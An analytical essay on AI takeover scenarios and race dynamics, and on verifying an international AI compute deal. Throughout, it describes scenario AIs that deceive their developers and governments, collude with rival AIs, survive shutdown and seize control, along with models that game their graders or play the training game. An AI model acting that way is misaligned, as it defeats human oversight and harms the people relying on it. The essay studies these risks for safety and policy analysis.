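The AIs then negotiate a settlement. DeepCent's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter for the US and its allies. A public arms-control treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months. Only top US officials know about the division of space, and a new AI designed by the other three enforces both agreements. Humanity keeps the Earth but loses three-quarters of outer space, which is at least a partial takeover. Kokotajlo found the sequence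 a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises.

### What changes when the nearest rival is domestic

Three close competitors would presumably neglect safety more than a single leader does, but the scenario doesn't test this. Steven gave race pressure little weight because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027* anyway. OpenBrain spends the same share in this scenario, and both of its rivals spend more.

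Competition even helps in some ways. Because the companies rush their models to market, the public sees the danger earlier, and the hospital deaths prepare people to take the memo seriously. A commenter on the scenario doubted this and guessed that a real change in attitudes would take about 10,000 deaths. Having more developers also raises the chance that one of them builds an aligned AI, though it raises the chance of a misaligned one too. Steven admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues.

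A close competitor also gives the government a replacement. In *AI 2027*, shutting down Agent-4 means going back to a weaker model. In the 2026 scenario, the President can give up Agent-4 and still have Elara-3. The one-month gap that keeps a company from pausing by itself also means the government loses less capability if it stops that company.

Much of the outcome still depends on China. Rivalry between American companies would be enough to produce the hasty releases, the unreadable reasoning and NeuroMorph's decision to live with its doubts. But Agent-4 survives its shutdown because China has a copy, and Washington merges OpenBrain into Elaris because China has moved ahead. Without China, Agent-4 might still have caused a catastrophe, but it would have had no powerful ally and much less to bargain with.

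Commercial rivalry doesn't have to lead towards superintelligence. In "Big AI", by the Centre for Future Generations, three American companies start out roughly level. By 2028 the five biggest care more about keeping customers than about raw capability, and they are rumoured to have quietly divided up the market. The scenario assumes that AI can't do original science. A company whose AI could speed up its research as much as OpenBrain's does would have far less reason to settle for keeping its customers.

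### Signs of commercial pressure

A one-month gap between American companies is realistic. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

These figures cover individual models, so they may include cases where a company overtook itself, and they leave out models that companies keep private. But CAISI put the best Chinese model about eight months behind, so the next company to overtake a leading American one will usually be American too.

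There is some evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

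A shorter test can be better than a longer one, and neither report showed that a dangerous model had passed testing. Both reports were also about public releases, whereas OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company, where it has no launch date to meet.

Companies have also written their competitors into their safety policies. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's later change to its pause pledge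 follows the same reasoning.

If every company kept to OpenAI's conditions, none could start a race to the bottom, because each could lower its standards only after another developer had lowered theirs. But a single reckless developer, possibly a Chinese one, would be enough to start the race.

### What the law could do

Companies that wanted to slow down together would run into antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between competitors to delay their products looks a lot like one. Acting for the sake of safety may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence.

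The suspicion has a basis. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of using a research-sharing pact to delay pollution controls. The companies settled. An agreement among AI developers could go wrong in a similar way, for instance by setting a weak standard that none of them had to exceed.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for agreements about safety. The Defense Production Act, which presidents use in these scenarios to merge companies, offers a narrower route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar arrangement might let AI companies agree on common tests or a joint pause, with officials present.

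A binding rule would avoid the problem, since companies don't need to agree with one another to obey the same law. Some rules exist already. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Under this law, OpenBrain would have had to tell California something about Agent-4, but it wouldn't have had to stop using the model. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company of that size.

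China often comes up when companies oppose such rules, as it did with California's SB 1047. OpenAI relied heavily on arguments about China in its 2025 comments on the government's AI plan, where it also asked for relief from state AI laws. Kulveit and colleagues point to a simpler motive, which is that regulation threatens future profits. Companies would presumably resist many of the same rules if China had no AI industry. But their case would be weaker, because officials will more readily impose a rule they think only costs companies money than one they think could make the country lose its lead.

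### Is a domestic race easier to halt?

A race between American companies ought to be easier to stop than a race between countries, because one government has authority over all the companies and doesn't need a treaty. It can send inspectors, demand documents and take a company to court, but it can't do these things to a Chinese company such as DeepSeek.

If three American companies are a month apart and China is eight months behind, a leader that stops alone has about a month before a rival catches up. A government that stops all three has about eight months, provided nobody steals a model in the meantime. That would be long enough for a repair like Agent-4's, but anyone planning a longer halt would have to consider China again.

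Companies could also try to escape strict rules by moving to another country. In the version of Critch's story with automated banks, some countries loosen their rules to attract the production web. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either loosen their own rules or lose importance. A threat to move is less credible from today's leading developers, because they need enormous numbers of chips and the US government already controls where many of those chips go.

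The bigger doubt is whether the government would use its power. In the 2026 scenario, the President acts on a finding of "more likely than not". Trump, by contrast, rejected a slowdown that the heads of several leading companies had said they supported. A single authority makes a halt possible, but it also lets one president prevent it by refusing.

The argument is much weaker for the gradual stories. A government can order three companies to stop training a model more easily than it can order millions of businesses to take back work they have given to AI, especially if doing so would raise prices and nobody could prove that the AI had done anything wrong. In Critch's story, governments find they can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

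## Can an AI takeover happen with no race at all?

One way to test how much of the takeover plot in *AI 2027* depends on the race is to remove every rival and check which steps still follow. Suppose OpenBrain is the only developer of advanced AI and no other company is close to it. China has no AI project, and the Pentagon has no enemy to worry about. Everything else in the scenario stays the same, including how OpenBrain trains its models.

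| Step in the plot | Without any rival |
|---|---|
| A company builds AGI | Still follows, probably later, because customers and investors want it anyway |
| AI automates AI research | Still follows, though OpenBrain could choose to go more slowly |
| China closes in | Disappears |
| Signs of misalignment appear | Still follows, because the fault comes from training |
| Leaders judge a pause too dangerous | Disappears, so the plot needs another reason to continue |
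| The AI gains power | Partly follows: people still want its products and advice, but the army has nobody to arm against |

Without a race, the plot stops making sense at the vote on Agent-4, because the committee would have little to lose by investigating first. The race explains the haste and the ignored warning. But even without it, Agent-4 would have the wrong goals and be capable enough to win if it got the chance.

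The test somewhat understates the race's effect, because it assumes that a developer without rivals would train its models in the same way. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, NeuroMorph adopts unreadable "neuralese" reasoning soon after OpenBrain does. A developer without rivals might have kept readable reasoning and caught the misalignment early. A race can therefore make misalignment more likely or harder to spot, even though misalignment doesn't require one.

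### How a model gets the wrong goals

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives six premises that together imply AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. He doesn't mention a race in any of the premises. The alignment premise is that it will be much harder to build an AI that never seeks power in unintended ways than one that merely looks good enough to deploy.

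Part of the difficulty, as Christiano also describes, is the gap between what developers want and what they can measure. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because training selects a model for how well it performs, whatever its reasons. If every exit in a set of training mazes has a green arrow beside it, the model may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

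Such faults could lead to disaster even if the developers mean well, as Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes).

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a partial real-world example. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher who helped publish an investigation by the AI risk organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI's agents had developed a "universal cheat". OpenAI trained them during a race, so the incident can't show that a slower developer would have avoided the fault. But the agents were trying to get at the system that graded them, and a developer with no rivals would also have to grade its models.

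### Reasons to carry on without a rival

A developer might carry on because it never sees a warning. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a single company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex. People score Alex's work on a wide range of tasks, and Alex learns from the scores. It comes to understand how this works, including that people sometimes give higher scores to answers that deceive them. Its best strategy, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", is to look safe at all times and to deceive people only where they won't notice.

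Magma penalises the bad behaviour it finds until its tests reveal no more. It then puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. As people lose track of what the copies are doing, Alex can do better by seizing control of its rewards than by continuing to please people. If Magma caught an early attempt, it would probably impose a large penalty, which might only teach Alex to be more patient.

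Magma's test results are clean, so nobody there has a warning to override. This account requires an AI that conceals its aims almost perfectly, which the models of 2026 did not manage. Carlsmith expects such warnings to become rarer as models improve, whether or not they are better aligned, because a more capable model can better predict what people will catch. A monopolist would have time to investigate but wouldn't know it needed to.

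An AI could also take over by accident, before anyone decides to deploy it. In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts another run of a system called HQU because a reviewer of his paper wants error bars. The world has already had one AI accident, and new international rules require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for large runs. According to *Clippy²*, a reader's commentary that quotes the story, this run is small enough to be exempt, and the researcher would have missed his deadline if he had needed approval.

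During the run, HQU comes across an old text about Clippy, an AI that turns on people to make paperclips. It notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. It can't tell whether it is Clippy, but it calculates that even a tiny chance of being Clippy has an astronomical expected value. All of this happens within a day.

The researcher's motives are a deadline and curiosity. He finds the work "technically sweet", a phrase Robert Oppenheimer used in 1954 to explain why physicists had gone ahead with the atomic bomb. Rotblat noticed a similar motive among his colleagues at Los Alamos. HQU's sudden change is harder to believe. One commenter who knew most of the research behind the story couldn't work out a design for HQU that fitted all the details. The loophole is much more plausible, since a rule that applies only to training runs above a certain size doesn't cover a dangerous run just below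 it.

Other developers might get warnings and believe they had dealt with them. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Karnofsky describes AIs that fake research data and steal money. Their developers train them to stop, and the incidents become rare. One colleague charts the decline and predicts that a big enough model will never cause an incident. Another thinks the models may just have become better at not getting caught, which would produce the same chart.

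A company could make A's mistake without any competitor. OpenBrain makes a similar one in *AI 2027* when it retrains Agent-4 and the warning signs go away. Cotra suggests the mistake would be easy to make because ordinary safety training could fix the faults that would embarrass a company or put off its customers. A model might then seem safe in every way its developer deals with day to day.

Finally, people may go ahead because they badly want what the AI can do. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees work for food and entertainment. They could design a vaccine during a pandemic or find a cure for cancer. Sooner or later somebody would give them real influence, even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees might seize power.

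A monopolist might find this harder to resist than a company with competitors, because it would keep all the profit while the whole world shared the risk. Carlsmith compares the problem to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer would also be a victim of its own AI's takeover.

### How much competition do these accounts assume?

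All of these accounts involve some competition. Carlsmith lists seven things that might lead someone to deploy a dangerous AI. Two involve rivals: keeping up with a competitor and stopping someone else from deploying first. The others are profit, power, prestige, the momentum of scientific discovery, and the chance to solve social problems. He also doubts that competition always lowers standards. Drug companies compete to be first, but regulation, legal liability and the market seem to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

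His chimpanzee example does depend on rivalry among the people who use the chimpanzees. A candidate who refuses their help loses the election to one who accepts it. A monopolist's customers would also compete with one another for markets, votes or military power, which could lead to the outcomes in the market-driven scenarios. Also removing this kind of rivalry would mean removing most of economic and political life.

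Magma has no competitor in Cotra's story, but she assumes that AI companies are "racing forward", meaning that they train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before the models become dangerous. A monopolist could do that out of ambition alone. Cotra adopts the assumption to explore what would happen if nobody stopped, without claiming that it is true. When she explains why she finds it plausible, she mentions a rival, "perhaps an authoritarian government", that everyone else would feel some pressure to beat. Her essay is therefore a good account of how a takeover could happen without a race, but it isn't evidence that a company without rivals would keep training more powerful models despite the danger.

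The race matters most in Karnofsky's story. A says that competing companies will get to market first, that a less cautious company will go ahead anyway, and that other countries will catch up with the US. A also uses the need to stay ahead as a reason not to spend more on security or safety research. Karnofsky calls this need "a big driver" of the catastrophe. Without rivals, A would have no good answer to B's point that regulation would at least buy some time, though A could still object that nobody knows how to use the time, because the research that might help is expensive and speculative.

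Gwern's story *Clippy²* comes closest to a takeover with no race. It mentions competitive pressure on MoogleBook, but only in the background. The researcher would presumably start the same run if his company had no competitors, as long as he still had a reviewer to satisfy.

### Would a careful monopolist succeed?

A monopolist has no rival to overtake it, so it can pause for as long as a repair takes, if it knows something is wrong and a repair is possible. People who mainly blame the race for takeover risk expect both conditions to hold once developers have enough time. Others think alignment is so hard that even a careful monopolist would probably fail.

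The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues can make this disagreement more exact. It assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough capability. A team with no rival does so, and its chance of disaster is zero. If the best anyone can achieve is instead a 60% chance that the AI is safe, a monopolist has a 40% chance of disaster. Two racers with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 have an 80% chance, as before, so the race accounts for half of the danger. The dispute is about how safe an AI developers can build now, and how fast that would improve if they waited.

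Several kinds of research could raise it. Karnofsky hopes for methods of reading a model's aims directly, for AIs with deliberately limited abilities, and for AIs that check one another. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), guessed that a takeover would be about a third as likely if researchers had three years to work with near-human AI before it became superintelligent. That would still leave a good deal of risk.

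Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are much more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a company called Galvanic trains Sable, a model with long-term memory that performs better the more machines it runs on (AI in Context, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Galvanic is fairly careful, and humanity dies out anyway. They guess that real companies are less careful, because their executives take only precautions that don't slow them down (If Anyone Builds It, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*).

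The best argument for pessimism is Carlsmith's point that engineers could learn from many crashes while making planes and rockets safe, but a powerful misaligned AI might not allow a second attempt. Karnofsky compares the problem to King Lear's, who found out what his daughters were like only after he had given them his kingdom. A monopolist with 20 years to spare could run far more tests than OpenBrain, but it would run all of them while people were still in control, so they might not show how the AI would act once it had power.

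Time could still help if it led to ways of understanding a model that didn't depend on observing its behavior. A monopolist could also refuse to build anything stronger until it had such methods. A company that cautious might never build superintelligence, but it wouldn't cause a takeover either. The claim that a careful monopolist would fail therefore applies to one that is careful by ordinary commercial standards and eventually goes ahead without proof. That seems to describe most companies, but the story of Galvanic can't show how likely failure is, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose the ending. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including one by Carlsmith.

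If the race is the main problem, governments should focus on giving developers time. They could enforce the same safety standards on every company, or merge the leading projects so that they no longer compete. Developers could then do the safety work that the race had made them skip, and build superintelligence afterward.

If alignment is the main problem, a merger would only change which developer fails, so the rules would also have to bind a company with no competitors. They might require it to show that the risk is low before it trains a stronger model, as B wants, and they would have to cover routine experiments like the one in Gwern's story. Someone who mainly blames the race could welcome a single, well-run international project to build superintelligence, but someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fears would want to ban that too. Both could support a long, agreed slowdown but would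 disagree about whether it should end after a fixed number of years or only when somebody had shown how to build a safe AI.

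## How do scenarios end the race, and could such a deal be verified?

A long, agreed slowdown would need terms that both countries accept and a way for each to check on the other. In *AI 2027* the AIs negotiate the terms, and by then nobody can check them properly. In *AI 2040* the two governments make a deal earlier, while people still understand what they are signing.

### Treaties that AIs negotiate

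In the race ending of *AI 2027*, each country has armed itself by 2029 on the advice of an AI that is secretly cooperating with the other country's AI. The two governments then announce a peace deal that the AIs proposed. Both will retire their current AIs and build a joint replacement, Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is supposed to be enforcing the treaty. It will run on new tamper-evident chips that can't run anything else and that will replace all the old chips within a year. Human engineers can inspect how the chips are made with fairly simple tools, so neither government has to trust the other's AI.

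Much of this verification is sound. The engineers could confirm that the chips run only Consensus-1, but not what goals Consensus-1 has. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have designed it to pursue a mixture of their own goals. The treaty is a real bargain between those two AIs, which had been relying on informal understandings and wanted something more binding.

A human negotiator also has his own interests and might sign a bad treaty to further his career, but his colleagues can read the draft and object. In the scenario's 2029, nobody in Washington or Beijing can judge the design of a superintelligence without asking one, and the only two available wrote the treaty. Each AI could gain by exposing the other's tricks, but both gain more by escaping human control, so their rivalry doesn't keep them honest.

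In the slowdown ending, America's negotiator, Safer-4, is loyal and reports its talks with DeepCent-2 truthfully to the White House. DeepCent-2, which negotiates for China, lies about the talks to Beijing. As a result, American officials know what they are agreeing to, but Chinese officials don't.

The strongest argument for AI-enforced treaties comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Treaties often fail because a government can't bind its successors, and because the people who run an institution die, change their minds or take bribes. An institution run by AGI could avoid these problems by storing its goals exactly and having many copies check one another and correct any that had drifted. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military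 powers set it up and let it defend itself. Two hostile states could then rely on a treaty that their future leaders couldn't break.

This argument works only if people can give the AI the goals they intended. If they can't, the wrong goals become permanent, as they do with Consensus-1. The slowdown therefore has to start before alignment is solved, and AI enforcement of the treaty has to wait until afterward. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* follows this order, with governments and human inspectors running the deal for about ten years before AIs take over any part of it.

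### The deal in *AI 2040*

In *AI 2040*, several alarming incidents in the late 2020s convince the American government that it has lost control of events. The president proposes a joint regulatory regime to China. *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two countries, which don't trust each other, bring the world's AI chips under shared supervision:

1. They control new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments tell these firms to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to make sure.
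2. They trace existing chips. Most are in datacentres that need a power station's worth of electricity. Sales records lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed datacentres, or "whitesites", where auditors from the other country can inspect the monitoring equipment.

Existing companies keep training models in these datacentres, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and put huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that the aim is for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

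The ten-year pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). But the AI Futures Project also worries about going too slowly, because treaties tend to collapse and because better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide.

The plan would also require companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations would mostly remain private. This would help outside safety researchers and let rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project wants rivals to catch up because it fears a monopoly. The plan also has to be reversible, so Kokotajlo wants the two countries to be able to destroy the datacentres built since the deal began. He points out that if the deal collapsed after years of building datacentres,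 the race would restart with 10 or even 100 times as much compute and go faster than if there had never been a deal.

Friedman reports that the plan would put Chinese datacentres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each country's datacentres are within easy reach of the other country. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The arrangement resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on for deterrence, except that both countries agree to be vulnerable.

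### What could a hidden 1.5% do?

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret Chinese project, using the 1.5% of compute that inspectors don't find, would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

China's AI compute in September 2026 was equal to about 2.6 million H100 chips, and 1.5% of that is 39,000. If these chips ran for ten years at 40% of their top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, with none failing and none added, they would perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. That is enough to train DeepSeek's R1 model more than 1,000 times, so the hidden project could train large models without much trouble. Research would be harder because it takes many experiments and, by that stage, many AI researchers running at once.

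How much it would struggle depends on how research speed varies with compute. Suppose that China would need two years to reach an intelligence explosion if it used all its compute:

| If research speed rises in proportion to | Speed with 1.5% of the compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.5% | 133 years |
| The square root of compute | 12% | 16 years |
| The cube root of compute | 25% | 8 years |

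The first row is probably too optimistic, because a lab with a hundred times the compute doesn't have good ideas a hundred times as fast. The other two rows are on either side of the AI Futures Project's ten years. But if China hid 5% of its compute instead of 1.5%, the 16 years would fall to 9. The hidden project could also read everything the open ones published. If that saved it half the work, the 16 years would fall to 8 even with 1.5% of the compute.

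One point in the plan's favour is that the open projects keep improving too, with far more compute, so a secret project might spend eight years reaching a level they had already passed. China would need to be well ahead of the open projects to dominate anyone. The most dangerous period would be a long pause at a fixed ceiling, when the secret project could catch up and then keep improving.

### Halting instead of pacing

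MIRI's researchers would set a much lower limit and keep it there. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty meant to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

| | *AI 2040* | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Continues up to a shared ceiling, which both countries raise together | Stops |
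| Training limits | Depend on what the models can do | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Research | Companies publish nearly all of it | The law bans work that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier |
| Who decides | Each country regulates its own companies; governments bargain over disputes | A US–China council, which other powers may join |

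MIRI's limit would rule out most of today's competitive models. R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, four times the limit. A fixed number is easier to check than "capability", which the two countries would have to define and test. But as algorithms improve, the same limit would allow more capable models. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2030 could be much more capable than one trained with the same number now. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training.

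Hidden chips are a bigger problem for a halt. The 39,000 chips in the example could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 18 hours, and no open projects would be moving ahead of the secret one. A ban on research would slow the secret project by depriving it of published ideas, but it would also require governments to decide which ideas scientists may work on, which is more intrusive than counting chips and harder to do fairly.

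Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable and don't think anyone knows how to align superintelligence. To someone who shares that view, a ceiling that rises on schedule only delays the dangerous level by a few years. Someone who expects the best human-level AIs to be good at alignment research, and safe enough to use for it, has reason to prefer *AI 2040*.

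The two groups agree that the US and China would have to bring every other country into the deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would offer other states security and access to AI, sanction those that refused, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

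### Tracing the chips

Both plans depend on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that inspectors could check many kinds of agreement without speculative technology. Rules about what happens in datacentres could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. But most of the components needed for verification are still at various stages of development, and the hardest task comes first.

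Inspectors would have to find the chips. The supply chain is unusually helpful because so few companies are involved and their records show who bought what, but smuggling makes those records less useful. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025. The gap between those figures is half of China's AI capacity in September 2026, so outsiders were nowhere near accounting for 98.5% of it. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, and under a deal China would have to declare its chips and open its companies' books. Even so, 98.5% seems an optimistic estimate of how much suspicious inspectors could *confirm*.

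Better monitoring equipment can't help with datacentres that inspectors don't know about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a monitoring system, objected that a government could collude with its own companies to build such sites. The reply was that tracing chips is very important but outside the scope of the design, and that the solutions look more political than technical.

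Inspectors would then have to visit the datacentres, count the chips and check that nobody had tampered with the equipment. Arms-control inspectors have done similar work for decades, so people know how to organise it. AI adds the problem that inspectors might spy on the commercial and military secrets held in a datacentre. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists physical inspection, protection against leaks and large-scale monitoring among the core tasks that nobody has started or that are not on track.

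### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether a datacentre is serving customers or training a forbidden model, without seeing everything it handles. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a *network tap* on every cable that carries information in or out. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable without disturbing it.

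The tap turns the traffic into a *hash*, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, which reveal nothing by themselves, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains that these data go into a secure computer that both sides rely on. The computer reports only what they have agreed to share, such as whether the work matched the operator's declaration.

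Random checks can work well. If 1% of a datacentre's work broke the rules and inspectors checked 300 random pieces of it, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The operator can't alter the records afterwards, because it has already handed over the fingerprints. But the AIs themselves mustn't build or run the checking system. American diplomats learn this in *AI 2027* when DeepCent-2 passes tests in datacentres whose security it controls.

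Cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps *inside* a datacentre, where far more data flow, would add about 0.2% to 1.5% to the upfront cost. These taps would probably have to sample the traffic instead of recording all of it. The basic parts are ordinary commercial hardware, but engineers still have to work out how to secure them and fit them into a working datacentre.

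Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that specialists had mostly agreed on a minimum workable verification system and were finishing the papers that describe it. That is still far from equipment that two hostile governments have tried to break. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the remaining work will take one to two years. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in demand for them, but its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* raises a problem that engineers can't solve. The builders need governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim, such as that a model has passed certain tests.

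### Whistleblowers and spies

Other methods are meant to find undeclared projects. Scher and colleagues list interviews with researchers, whistleblower protection, power-use monitoring, surprise inspections and spying. Most of these exist already. Governments also watch each other's building sites by satellite. A large AI project needs a lot of electricity and skilled staff, which could help reveal it.

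The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for some caution about relying on whistleblowers in a secretive state. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the programme's scale only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An AI project of 39,000 chips would need far fewer people. It would also need power and cooling for tens of megawatts of equipment, but many factories use that much power.

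No single method would catch a determined cheat, so designers of verification schemes want several that fail in different ways. A government that hid chips from the sales records would also have to hide the building that housed them, keep its staff silent and do without those chips in its ordinary datacentres. As Katzke and Futerman argue, verification needn't be perfect, as long as neither state puts too high a value on winning alone.

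### Would either country accept the bargain?

Being able to verify that a country is keeping a deal doesn't give that country a reason to keep it. This is why Friedman doubts that America would give up its lead on terms Beijing would accept. He adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control essential parts of the chip supply and would want something in return for their cooperation. The plan also requires America to command its companies as China does, and China to be as open to auditors as America is.

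To deal with the problem of the lead, Kokotajlo now proposes that the US regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks the US would give up less than it seems to, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow along with it. That is plausible while Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, but it would become less plausible as they did more of their own research. The US would also have less to offer in the talks if it had already slowed down.

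The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China might not feel it needed a deal. China is about eight months behind in AI, but it leads in batteries, robots, electricity generation and many other industries, and may not believe that an eight-month lag could be fatal. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this would weaken China's reason to sign but strengthen America's, since the party that is falling behind always has more to gain. The reply is fair, but it implies that only the side falling behind would be keen to sign. A deal needs both sides to be worried at the same time, either about losing or about AI itself.

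The essay's better objection is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how models might learn on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American ones want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they yell at and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban. Governments usually sign treaties to avoid settling disputes this way. The AI Futures Project replies that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and says it would welcome a better proposal. That may be true once the deal exists, but a government would surely want to know how disagreements would be settled before it let its rival threaten a large part of its economy.

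The threat to destroy datacentres makes this worse because nobody could be sure when to carry it out, which is also a problem with the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also destroy everyone's datacentres just to gain an advantage. Friedman fears that in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike or seize the other's datacentres first.

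The public could also object to the deal, because if nearly all AI runs in monitored datacentres and the whole economy runs on AI, the monitors could see almost everything people do. *AI 2040* reserves some compute for services that keep no records of customers' conversations, but the essay points out that nothing would stop the two governments from quietly dropping this rule. The AI Futures Project answers that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that the deal would still work even if much more AI use were private.

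### What arms control suggests

Nuclear treaties show that enemies can verify a deal for decades. The START treaty of 1991 and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for most of three decades, and New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

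The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is more worrying because it failed even though verification worked. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main commitments, but the US left in 2018 because a new president thought it was a bad deal. *Introducing Plan A* cites these cases as a reason to get the benefits of a deal within a decade or two. The cases also support Friedman's view that an agreement has to remain acceptable to governments that didn't negotiate it.

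Kokotajlo sees one useful similarity between an AI deal and nuclear arms control, which is that the leading power limits itself to get an agreement. He thinks the differences favour an AI deal. A country's own bombs are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator, but either could happen with superintelligence. The US therefore has selfish reasons to want limits on its own AI. He prefers to compare the deal to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials coordinated every day despite distrusting each other, even while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. But those countries had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them. The comparison would fit only if misaligned AI looked about as threatening.

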